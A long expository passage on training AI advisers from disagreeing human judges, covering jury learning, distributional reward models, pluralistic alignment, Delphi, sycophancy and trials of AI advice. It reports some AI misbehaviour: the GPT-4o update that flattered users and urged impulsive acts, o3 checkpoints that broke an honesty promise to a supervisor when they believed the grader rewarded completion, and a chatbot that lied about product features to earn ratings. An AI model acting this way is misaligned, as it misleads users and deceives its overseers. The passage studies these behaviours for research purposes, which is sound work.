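The same principle applies to an adviser that writes whole replies. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy on each next word, so training on all twenty judges' replies teaches the adviser to give each kind of reply about as often as the judges did. Later training can undo this. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current ways of training models to follow instructions make them worse at matching the spread of people's answers.

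### Predicting each judge

A soft label of 0.7 doesn't show whether the same three of ten judges dissent in every case. If they do, they may share an outlook that the adviser could learn. To find out, the developer can train a model that takes a case and a judge's identity and predicts how likely that judge is to give each verdict.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. An ensemble has a separate model for each judge. A multi-label model has one output per judge, and a multitask model has a shared part that reads the text and a small separate part for each judge. In the last two designs, what the model learns about language from one judge's answers helps it predict the others'.

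All three designs work poorly when most judges have answered few items. In GoEmotions, a dataset about the emotions in short texts, some people labelled 3 items and others up to 4,800. Belay and colleagues therefore group judges who tend to agree. They calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of judges on the items both have answered, then cluster the judges using 1 − kappa as the distance between them. They use each group's majority answer as a training target.

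Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, modelling these groups worked better than modelling individuals or the overall majority. However, the researchers scored every method against the majority label, so the results don't show that the group models predict minority views any better. They are still a good reason to group judges when data are scarce.

### The Learning with Disagreements competition

The best comparison of such methods is a recurring competition called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, which 15 teams entered. Teams predicted the share of people who gave each answer and the answers of particular people. The four tasks were to spot irony, rate sarcasm, rate how closely two questions match in meaning, and label the pairs of statements from VariErr. The table shows the average error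 in predicting individuals' answers, where 0 is perfect.

| Task | People | Overall winner | Best system on the task | Always giving the most common answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Matching questions | 4 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Pairs of statements | 4 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

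The winner was wrong about irony 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a program that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that program. Predicting the share of people who saw irony went better. The winner was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a program that always predicted the most common split.

The low errors on the last two tasks are less impressive than they look, because each test had only 50 items and the four people involved had each labelled hundreds of other items. The best systems also used these people's explanations of their answers, which is some evidence that explanations help a model predict a judge's answers. In every task, the people in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well any system predicts a new judge's answers.

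Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the winning system, which gives a language model, Gemma 3 12B, some of a person's earlier answers followed by the new item, and calculates the probability of each possible answer. The researchers first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets, most of them about variation in people's answers, and then on the competition's data, with one person's answers at a time. To predict the share of people who give each answer, the system combines its predictions for individuals. The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also predicts individuals' answers first.

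The earlier answers mattered most. When Sorensen and Choi included only one of them in the prompt, the error rose from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 on matching questions. Removing demographic details, such as age and gender, made a significant difference only on irony, where the difference was small. Sorensen reports a similar result for descriptions of people's values that a model infers from their answers. Groups based on these descriptions predicted answers far better than demographic groups of the same size. A developer will therefore learn more about a former carer from twenty of their verdicts than from their age and nationality.

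### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individuals' verdicts, the developer can decide whose predicted verdicts count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Jury Learning*, using a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. They trained a model to predict each person's rating from numerical summaries of the comment, the person and the groups the person belongs to.

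The developer then describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The program selects people from the dataset to form 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of these averages.

The predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90, and a version of the new model that was given only people's groups was off by 0.81. So the model had learned how people differ from others in their group. For Black participants, the error fell from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65. Juries designed by 16 moderators of online communities reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions on average, mostly on more divisive comments.

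Suppose the model predicts that 75% of former carers, 25% of dementia nurses and 40% of the public would tell the daughter to take her leave now. A jury with four seats for each group has 5.6 expected votes out of 12 for taking leave now, so the adviser would recommend against it. If the developer gives one of the nurses' seats to another former carer, the expected votes rise to 6.1 and the advice reverses.

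The value choice therefore moves to the selection of jurors. Gordon and colleagues accept this, writing that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company could hide behind a jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. They reply that ordinary training data already contain an implicit jury, which in their dataset was 74% white. A company can publish an explicit jury, and people can test it and object to it. The researchers' software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. In the daughter's case, changing one seat is enough, so the adviser should not present the verdict as settled.

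This reply is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't settle who should be on the jury. The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't correct one another's oversights as real judges can in discussion.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Predicted verdicts don't by themselves teach an adviser to write good replies. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and an ordinary reward model gives each reply one number however much judges disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, also proposed a model that outputs a distribution of scores. Their simplest version gives each reply an average μ and a spread σ. It learns from ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them, by minimising this loss whenever a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

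loss = −ln Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose "keep working" has an average of 1.2 and a spread of 1.5, and "take leave" has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5. The model then predicts that 55% of judges prefer "keep working".

The developer can make the adviser more cautious by rewarding a low percentile of the distribution instead of its average. The 10th percentile is −0.72 for "keep working" and 0.36 for "take leave", so the adviser would learn to recommend leave. This protects people who would find a reply very bad, but lowers the average somewhat.

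The spreads also help to detect hidden context across a whole dataset. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. This share was 0.89 when judges had all chosen the more helpful reply, and 0.77 when they had all chosen the less harmful one. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets of comparisons without telling the model which was which.

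It is hard to tell from a single comparison how much judgements vary, so Zhang and colleagues train on several judges' answers to each pair of replies, including ties and how strongly each judge preferred one reply. A difference in scores of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one.

They tested how often each model rated a pair of replies that divided judges as more contentious than a pair they agreed on. Ordinary reward models did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The version from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 55% and 57% on the two datasets, and the new models scored 58% to 65%. The new models also predicted the preferred reply about as accurately as ordinary models. They detect disagreement well enough to help a developer decide which cases to send to more judges, but not reliably enough to tell the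 daughter whether people disagree about her question.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

A spread shows that judges disagree, but not which views the same judges tend to hold. If the developer knows which group each judge belongs to, it can fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. Every reply then gets one score from the former carers' model, another from the nurses' model, and so on. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that this depends on fixed groups and can fail when data are sparse.

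Its alternative is to train a set of reward models that together reproduce the judges' split. If 60% of judges prefer A to B, about 60% of the models should score A higher. This doesn't require information about who made each comparison, but without that information nobody can recover the judges' actual outlooks. If judges split evenly on two questions, for example, there is no way to tell whether the same people agreed with each other both times. A model could therefore combine views that no real judge holds together, which Leong wanted to avoid by imitating individuals.

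*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps a record of who made each comparison. It learns a few reward functions that all judges share, and a set of weights for each judge:

reward for judge n = wₙ₁v₁ + wₙ₂v₂ + … + wₙₖvₖ

One function might come to reward protecting the daughter's income, and another might come to reward spending time with her mother. A judge who cares about both would have a large weight on each function. The developer can then assemble a jury from the judges' personal reward models.

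The same idea can help the adviser learn about the daughter herself. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes VPL, a method that selects the most informative comparisons and infers a person's outlook from only a few of them, without demographic data. But predictions for individuals are still unreliable. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward model picked the reply that met a particular user's criteria 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

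### How much data each judge has to provide

| Method | What it needs from each judge | What happens to a judge with little data |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | One answer, with no identity | The answer counts fully in the share for that case |
| A separate model for each judge | Probably hundreds of answers | The model learns almost nothing about them |
| Earlier answers in a prompt | About 16 to 35 on average in the winning system | The prediction drifts towards what most people would say |
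| Groups based on agreement | Enough cases in common with other judges to calculate kappa | They may end up in the wrong group |
| Jury learning | At least 20 ratings in Gordon and colleagues' data | The prediction relies more on their demographic groups |
| A reward model with a spread | One comparison, with no identity | Their view becomes part of the spread |
| Shared reward functions with personal weights | Enough comparisons to estimate a few weights | The weights are unreliable |

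When a model has little data on a judge, it has to rely on similar people's answers to predict that judge's. Gordon and colleagues warn that this can erase unusual views, and the judges with the least data may well come from the groups that are hardest to recruit. The developer should therefore measure the error for each group and for judges with few answers, as well as overall.

These requirements are hard to meet with slow judgements, because thirty judgements of two hours each would take a judge 60 hours. The developer could instead ask each judge for fast verdicts on thirty short cases, use those to learn the judge's outlook, and keep slow judgements for a few important cases. This would work only if people's fast verdicts reflect their outlooks, so the developer would have to test that first.

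### What the daughter should see

Even when an adviser can predict several judgements, the developer still has to decide what it should tell the daughter. Sorensen distinguishes three aims, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) first set out. The adviser can show the range of reasonable answers, follow a chosen outlook, or give each answer as often as people in the population do.

#### Showing the range of reasonable answers

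Sorensen calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The developer can add limits, for example to exclude dangerous advice. The adviser might tell the daughter:

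> Most people wouldn't resign yet, but they disagree about what you should do instead. Some would keep working, arrange daily visits and save the six months' leave for when your mum can't live alone. Others would take the leave now, while she can still enjoy having you there. A minority would resign, because they think a parent who is losing her memory matters more than any job. Whichever you choose, she needs someone to look in every day, starting this week, and a cooker that turns itself off.

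The daughter asked what to do, and if she is exhausted, three respectable options may not help her. The adviser can still suggest a next step, as in the last sentence of the reply, because people who disagree about the whole decision often agree about that. It can also recommend one option and explain who would disagree and why. It should save replies with several options for contested questions, although the Arabic study suggests that models can't yet identify these reliably.

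The way developers grade replies could make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to unclear requests. It gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations, and 6.94 to replies that asked the user to clarify. An adviser trained with such a grader might learn to list every option when it should ask the daughter about her brother.

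Another objection is that some minority views are mistaken or harmful. Sorensen warns of false balance, in which a reply gives a weak view the same standing as a strong one, and suggests stating how much support each answer has. The developer can also leave out any view that depends on a false claim, such as that everyone with early dementia needs full-time care within a year. Views that rest on values are harder to screen, because deciding which are reasonable is as much a value choice as picking a jury. The developer should at least publish its rule and some examples of views it excludes.

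Showing a range of views may not require complicated methods. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a set of tests on health questions and found that a simply prompted model covered more of the relevant values than a system that combines several models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several viewpoints.

#### Following a chosen outlook

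In steerable pluralism, the user or developer names an outlook and the adviser answers faithfully from it. Suppose the daughter has mentioned that she was brought up to put family first:

> Since family comes first for you, I'd take the six months' leave now, while your mum is well enough to enjoy it. I wouldn't resign yet, because she has asked you not to, and listening to her is part of looking after her. Before the leave ends, I'd ask her doctor whether she can still live alone. If she can't, resigning would fit what you believe. The best argument against this plan is that you may need the leave more next year.

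This gives her a decision she can act on, and nobody else's values override her own. But it could flatter her by repeating what she already thinks, so the reply ends with the best argument against its plan. Sorensen also warns that broad labels can turn people into stereotypes. "Family first" could mean living with her mother or paying for excellent care, so the adviser should ask which she means.

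A model can also reach the right conclusions without following the outlook. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could follow different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one field, models gave similarly accurate answers even though some followed the organisation's values much more closely than others. The developer can test for this by changing a fact that matters to the outlook, such as the mother's wishes, and checking that the advice changes accordingly.

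#### Matching the population's shares

In distributional pluralism, the adviser gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Suppose nine of the twenty judges say "keep working", seven say "take leave" and four say "resign". The daughter might then read:

> Keep your job, arrange for someone to visit your mum every day, and save the leave until she needs you more.

She would get this reply 45% of the time, advice to take leave 35%, and advice to resign 20%. Two women who sent identical messages could get opposite advice, and neither would know that the other answers existed. Such a model is therefore a poor adviser for one person, but it is more useful to a developer who wants to predict how a population would judge a new case. Sorensen also notes that the model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first removes unreasonable answers.

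By default, models don't match the split in human judgements well. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research that found language models are generally poor at predicting human disagreement. Russo and colleagues found one likely reason when they compared human and model rationales for verdicts on Reddit dilemmas. Ten values made up 81.6% of those the models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten values people mentioned most.

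To address this, the researchers counted how often people cited each of 60 values on each topic. For each answer, they then drew a different set of values in proportion to those counts and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. This improved the match between models' and people's verdicts by 64.3%. Giving the model an age and gender to imitate had not helped, which is further evidence that a developer should record judges' values as well as their demographic details.

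A single reply can also state the share of the population that holds each view, so that the daughter learns how opinion divides instead of receiving one view chosen at random. Shares estimated from only twenty judges are imprecise, so the adviser should round them, for example by saying that "roughly half" would keep working.

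## Checking whether the adviser gives better advice

An adviser can leave the daughter worse off than if she had never asked, even if it describes several views fluently or follows one faithfully. The developer can check its advice with four tests, each more expensive than the last.

| Test | How to run it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on unseen cases | Keep some cases out of training, then compare the adviser's verdicts with the same judges' verdicts | Whether other people would agree |
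| Agreement with unseen judges | Compare its verdicts with those of people who supplied no training data | Whether they would still agree after more thought |
| Agreement with slower or later judgements | Give judges two hours for each case, or ask them again weeks later | Whether the advice works |
| Consequences | Give people in the daughter's position different advisers at random, and follow them for months | Whether the measured outcomes are the ones that matter |

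Passing the first test is weak evidence that an adviser will pass the last, because the first test doesn't check the judges' verdicts. Suppose the judges read the full version of the daughter's case in a minute, and most overlook the six months' leave and tell her to resign. An adviser trained on their verdicts will probably tell a son in a similar position to resign too. The judges, answering just as quickly, will agree, and the adviser will pass the first test. If the son follows the advice, he will give up a job he could have kept.

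A high overall score can also hide failures on hard cases when most test cases are easy. If nine in ten are easy, an adviser that matches the judges on 97% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones scores 92.8% overall. With two options per case, that adviser does little better than chance on the hard cases, where people most need advice.

The second and third tests each remove one weakness. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of contractors they hadn't learned from almost as well as those of contractors they had, but both groups had passed the same screening. A harder version of the second test would leave a whole group, such as former carers, out of training and test the adviser on them. In the third test, a judge with two hours would probably notice the overlooked leave, but even a careful judge can only predict what will happen to the daughter.

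Test cases also have to be new to the model. Johnson and colleagues warn that models' training text already includes many published psychology experiments, so a tester should keep the structure of such a problem and change its surface details. They also want testers to judge both the answer and the reasoning behind it.

### Delphi and the limits of agreement

The best-known model trained on moral judgements is Delphi, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and outputs a judgement, such as "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white Americans (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025).

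Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which was given no examples to learn from. Delphi still matched 86.9% when trained on only a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that many of the test judgements were easy to learn.

Delphi could also respond to context. The researchers wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of detail. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. When an added detail changed people's judgements, Delphi's judgements always moved in the same direction as theirs, though agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change counted too.

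Delphi also failed in ways that hardly affected its headline score. The researchers tested it on about 8,000 statements that a group of people has a particular human right. It rejected 1.3% of them overall, but 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, where it did worst on statements about poor and homeless people. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. The Carnegie Council reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and that visitors to its public website easily got it to make racist and sexist judgements.

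Delphi's public website helped the researchers find such errors. A revised version of Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that people had sent Delphi over four million queries. The researchers collected some that it got wrong, asked people to judge them, and retrained it. The share of human-rights statements it rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. A developer could do the same with questions from people like the daughter, with their permission, since an ordinary test set may contain few of the situations in which the adviser makes mistakes.

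Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that this kind of model is unsafe however accurate it is. At best, it reproduces what one population thought when researchers polled it. People work out ethical views through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace, and a model can't be held responsible for its judgements. Talat, Blix and colleagues also point out that some of the training data isn't about morality. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a health problem rather than a moral one.

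Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes people's judgements and that releasing the data doesn't mean endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that telling someone an act is wrong is a recommendation, whatever the developer intended. That reply is convincing for a system that only outputs "it's wrong", but weaker for an adviser that gives the daughter reasons, tells her who would disagree and leaves the decision to her, because she can still argue with it. The critique of the evidence still applies to both, since 92.8% agreement with a population can't show that the population is right.

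### What a high rating measures

A developer can also ask people to rate the advice itself, and AI does well on this measure. *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, describes a study in which people rated language models' answers to moral questions as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. In another study, people rated an AI's moral reasoning as superior to a human's in virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

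Experts can be just as favourable towards AI advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants, in which experts compared models' advice on well-being with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The comparison was fairly demanding because Reddit users had already voted for the human answers.

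These ratings are good evidence that models write advice people find helpful and credible, but weaker evidence that the advice is wise. Someone reading an answer to another person's problem can judge whether it is clear and kind and considers both sides, but can't see what it leaves out or what happens next. For example, if the daughter's adviser wrote beautifully about duty but never asked how often her brother lets people down, most raters wouldn't notice the omission. A newspaper columnist also writes for the general reader, not just the person with the problem, so may choose an interesting argument over a reassuring one.

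One detail of the Reddit comparison supports this caution. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong.

### When training rewards agreement

If raters prefer agreeable answers, training on their ratings will make an adviser more agreeable. The daughter might write that she has already decided to resign. She will be more pleased to read "You know your mother best, so trust your instincts" than "You haven't mentioned the six months' leave". A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the answer helped her or only pleased her.

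OpenAI had this problem on a large scale with an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

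The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes might have caused the problem together, though each had seemed beneficial alone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the new reward weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models. Some testers had noticed the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had preferred it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users.

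Those A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward, since both depended on what users liked at the time. If a developer trains an adviser on approval and then tests it on approval, a model that flatters people can score well on both. At least one test has to use a kind of evidence that wasn't used in training.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, measured how appealing people find agreement from a chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly with three chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

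In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used an agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice than those who used a neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. They found no difference between the groups in intellectual humility or time spent with others. The study therefore gives modest evidence of harm, and strong evidence that people's ratings of a conversation don't reveal such effects.

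Partial remedies may be easy to implement. Stanford University (2026) reports that researchers made a model more critical by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". However, a critical answer isn't necessarily wise, and rewarding criticism could produce an adviser that objects to everything.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Replacing users with a careful grader doesn't remove the problem. A model may learn to give good advice, or it may learn to predict what the grader will reward and produce that. If the grader rewards good advice, both models behave identically, so none of the agreement tests can distinguish them.

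In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

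Of the two copies of a version from late in training, the one whose documents said the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

None of these versions had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks also involved coding and promises, and nobody has shown that training an adviser on rubrics has the same effect. But a developer could adapt the method by teaching one copy of the adviser that graders reward reassurance and another that they reward frankness. If only the first copy tells the daughter to trust her instincts, the adviser's usual frankness depends on its beliefs about grading, and that frankness may disappear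 in real use.

### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to ask for feedback once the person knows whether the advice worked. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers gave two chatbots almost the same rating at first, but much more often regretted following the one trained on immediate feedback.

The researchers also measured how much each customer benefited. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed. A customer who bought a product with the feature scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product. The average score was −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. The average was 0.43 with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes.

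In simulations, training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to them. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the products had it. This lie earns a good rating only if the customer rates the chatbot before discovering it.

Liang and colleagues' simulator works out the outcome without using the chatbot's statements, so the chatbot can't improve its reward by sounding more optimistic. They found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. The benefit also extended slightly to a separate test of how well models avoid making things up, where the model trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 0.44 for the original model.

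This is the clearest evidence that changing when people give feedback can improve what happens to them. But it is much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than what would follow from the daughter's decision. A simulator for her would have to predict how fast the illness progresses, whether her brother keeps his promise, and how she will feel about her choice in three years. If it underestimates how quickly people with dementia lose their independence, the adviser will learn to recommend waiting too long to get help. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events need a more flexible method.

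A developer could start with the parts of her decision that are easiest to simulate, such as her savings. For example, Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study that simulated what would happen to people's finances if they followed AI advice. Most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with over $1 million, while around 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. But a simulation can assume that people follow the advice for decades, which few would manage.

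MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that this advice would bring people closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, but that AI is poor at adjusting spending after a change in income. Six months without pay would be such a change, so the developer should test the daughter's budget separately.

### Trials with people who take the advice

The fourth test needs real people. The largest relevant trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned one of eight versions of the adviser and discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group discussed hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people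 had followed the advice and how they were doing.

Among people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who received advice about their hobbies. More than 60% followed the advice even when it was high-stakes. If the daughter behaves like these participants, an adviser's mistake will probably affect what she does.

The advice didn't make people feel better than talking about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so any lasting difference was probably small.

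Giving the adviser personal details about the user raised the share of users who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with the versions that lacked those details, but still no higher than in the control group.

These results don't show that the advice was bad. Talking about a problem may be less pleasant than talking about a hobby, and good advice can be upsetting. If the adviser tells the daughter that her mother's needs will grow, she will probably feel worse that evening but be better prepared in winter. Two to three weeks is also too short to judge a decision like hers. The trial can't show whether AI advice is better or worse than advice from a friend or a professional, because nobody received either. It does show that neither a high rate of following advice nor a successful conversation is evidence that the advice helped.

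The researchers also screened every reply and replaced potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. They found potentially harmful content in only 0.09% of the model's messages. This is reassuring about ordinary questions, but the participants were not in crisis and each had only one conversation.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI every day for five days, with or without personalisation. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. A developer who compares a new adviser with one that people have used for months may therefore be measuring familiarity. Both groups should be new to their adviser when the comparison starts.

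AI can improve well-being in some settings. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a support app for students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students offered the app, and the app also helped maintain or improve some positive moods. The analysis included students who barely used the app, so the result isn't just due to leaving out the less enthusiastic ones. But encouraging students to look after themselves is easier than advising someone on whether to resign, and neither this trial nor the British one tested a model trained on carefully collected judgements.

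### When a model can beat its teacher

The evidence so far gives reasons for caution. One reason for optimism is that older research shows a model trained only on an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each psychologist's judgements. These models usually agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that a model of a university admissions committee predicted students' later performance better than the committee itself. Researchers use the term "judgemental bootstrapping" for replacing people's judgements with those of a model fitted to them.

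It works by removing inconsistency. Suppose a dementia nurse forecasts how long each of 100 people can go on living alone. Each forecast J is the sum of a consistent part M, which a simple rule could reproduce, and an error e caused by tiredness, mood or the order of the files. If the errors have nothing to do with the actual outcome Y, then

correlation(J, Y) = correlation(M, Y) × √(variance of M / variance of J)

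Suppose the consistent part accounts for 64% of the variation in the nurse's forecasts. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so if the rule's forecasts have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcomes, the nurse's forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40. The rule was derived entirely from the nurse's forecasts, but it does better because it is applied the same way every time.

This fails when e contains real information. For example, the nurse may depart from the usual rule because a patient seems confused in a way the file doesn't record, and removing e then makes the forecasts worse. A rule also copies any mistake the nurse makes consistently.

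Dawes later found that random weights often did about as well as the experts' own, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. So the experts may have contributed mainly by knowing which facts matter. That is encouraging for a developer, who could ask a nurse which facts matter instead of collecting thousands of judgements, but it is hardly evidence that a model can learn someone's wisdom.

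For an AI adviser, bootstrapping is most promising in forecasting, because the developer can compare predictions about falls, care costs or the next stage of dementia with what happened to several hundred families, and see whether the model predicts more accurately than the nurses. However, a language model's judgements can change when someone retells the same story in different words, so the model may remove the nurses' inconsistency but introduce its own.

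The finding doesn't carry over to whether the daughter ought to resign, because no later event will settle that question. Goldberg could check judgements against diagnoses, and Dawes could check them against students' results. A model can apply a judge's values more consistently by removing the judge's random changes of mind, but if the judge gives too little weight to what the mother wants, the model will do so every time.

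Consistency could still have some value. The developer could show a judge the judge's own quick verdict and the model's prediction without saying which is which, allow two hours for thought, and then ask which one the judge endorses. If judges usually choose the model's prediction, the model has probably removed slips that they would want to correct. That result would count towards passing the third test, but not the fourth.

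### The comparison that is missing

A developer can directly test whether slow or discussed judgements produce a better adviser than fast ones by training three copies of the same model on the same cases, changing only how the judges reached their verdicts. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The Oxford and Ought project tried to predict slow judgements on factual questions and didn't train an adviser. Liang and colleagues changed when the feedback came, but not how much thought went into it.

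The same group of judges could provide the fast, slow and discussed data on the same cases. Each judge would give one verdict after a minute, another after two hours alone, and a third after an hour's discussion with three others. As with the staged timers, some judges should skip the early stages. Others should spend the last hour alone instead of in discussion, because any benefit of discussion might just come from having more time.

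The developer would need to make two comparisons. The first would use advisers trained on 1,000 judgements of each kind, to show which kind the model learns more from. The second would use advisers trained on as many judgements of each kind as judges can make in 2,000 hours, to show which kind is worth collecting. Ignoring breaks and preparation, that is 1,000 slow judgements, about 670 discussed ones or 120,000 fast ones. Slow judgements could easily produce the best adviser in the first comparison but not in the second.

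Agreement alone can't settle either comparison, because an adviser trained on fast or slow verdicts will probably be best at predicting new judges' verdicts of the same kind. The developer should therefore test every adviser against all three kinds of verdict from new judges. If the adviser trained on fast verdicts predicts slow verdicts as well as the one trained on slow verdicts does, there is little reason to pay for slow judgements.

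If it doesn't, the developer needs a trial. People facing decisions about care would receive one of the three advisers at random, and the researchers would choose the outcomes in advance. These might include whether people discovered an option they had missed, whether they regretted their choice a year later, and how the parent was doing and felt about it. The number of people each adviser needs is roughly

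n = 16 / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A difference of 0.2, like the one in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, needs 400 people per adviser. A difference of 0.1 needs 1,600, or 4,800 for all three, about twice as many as in the British trial. Slow judgements would have to improve the advice considerably before a small trial could detect it.
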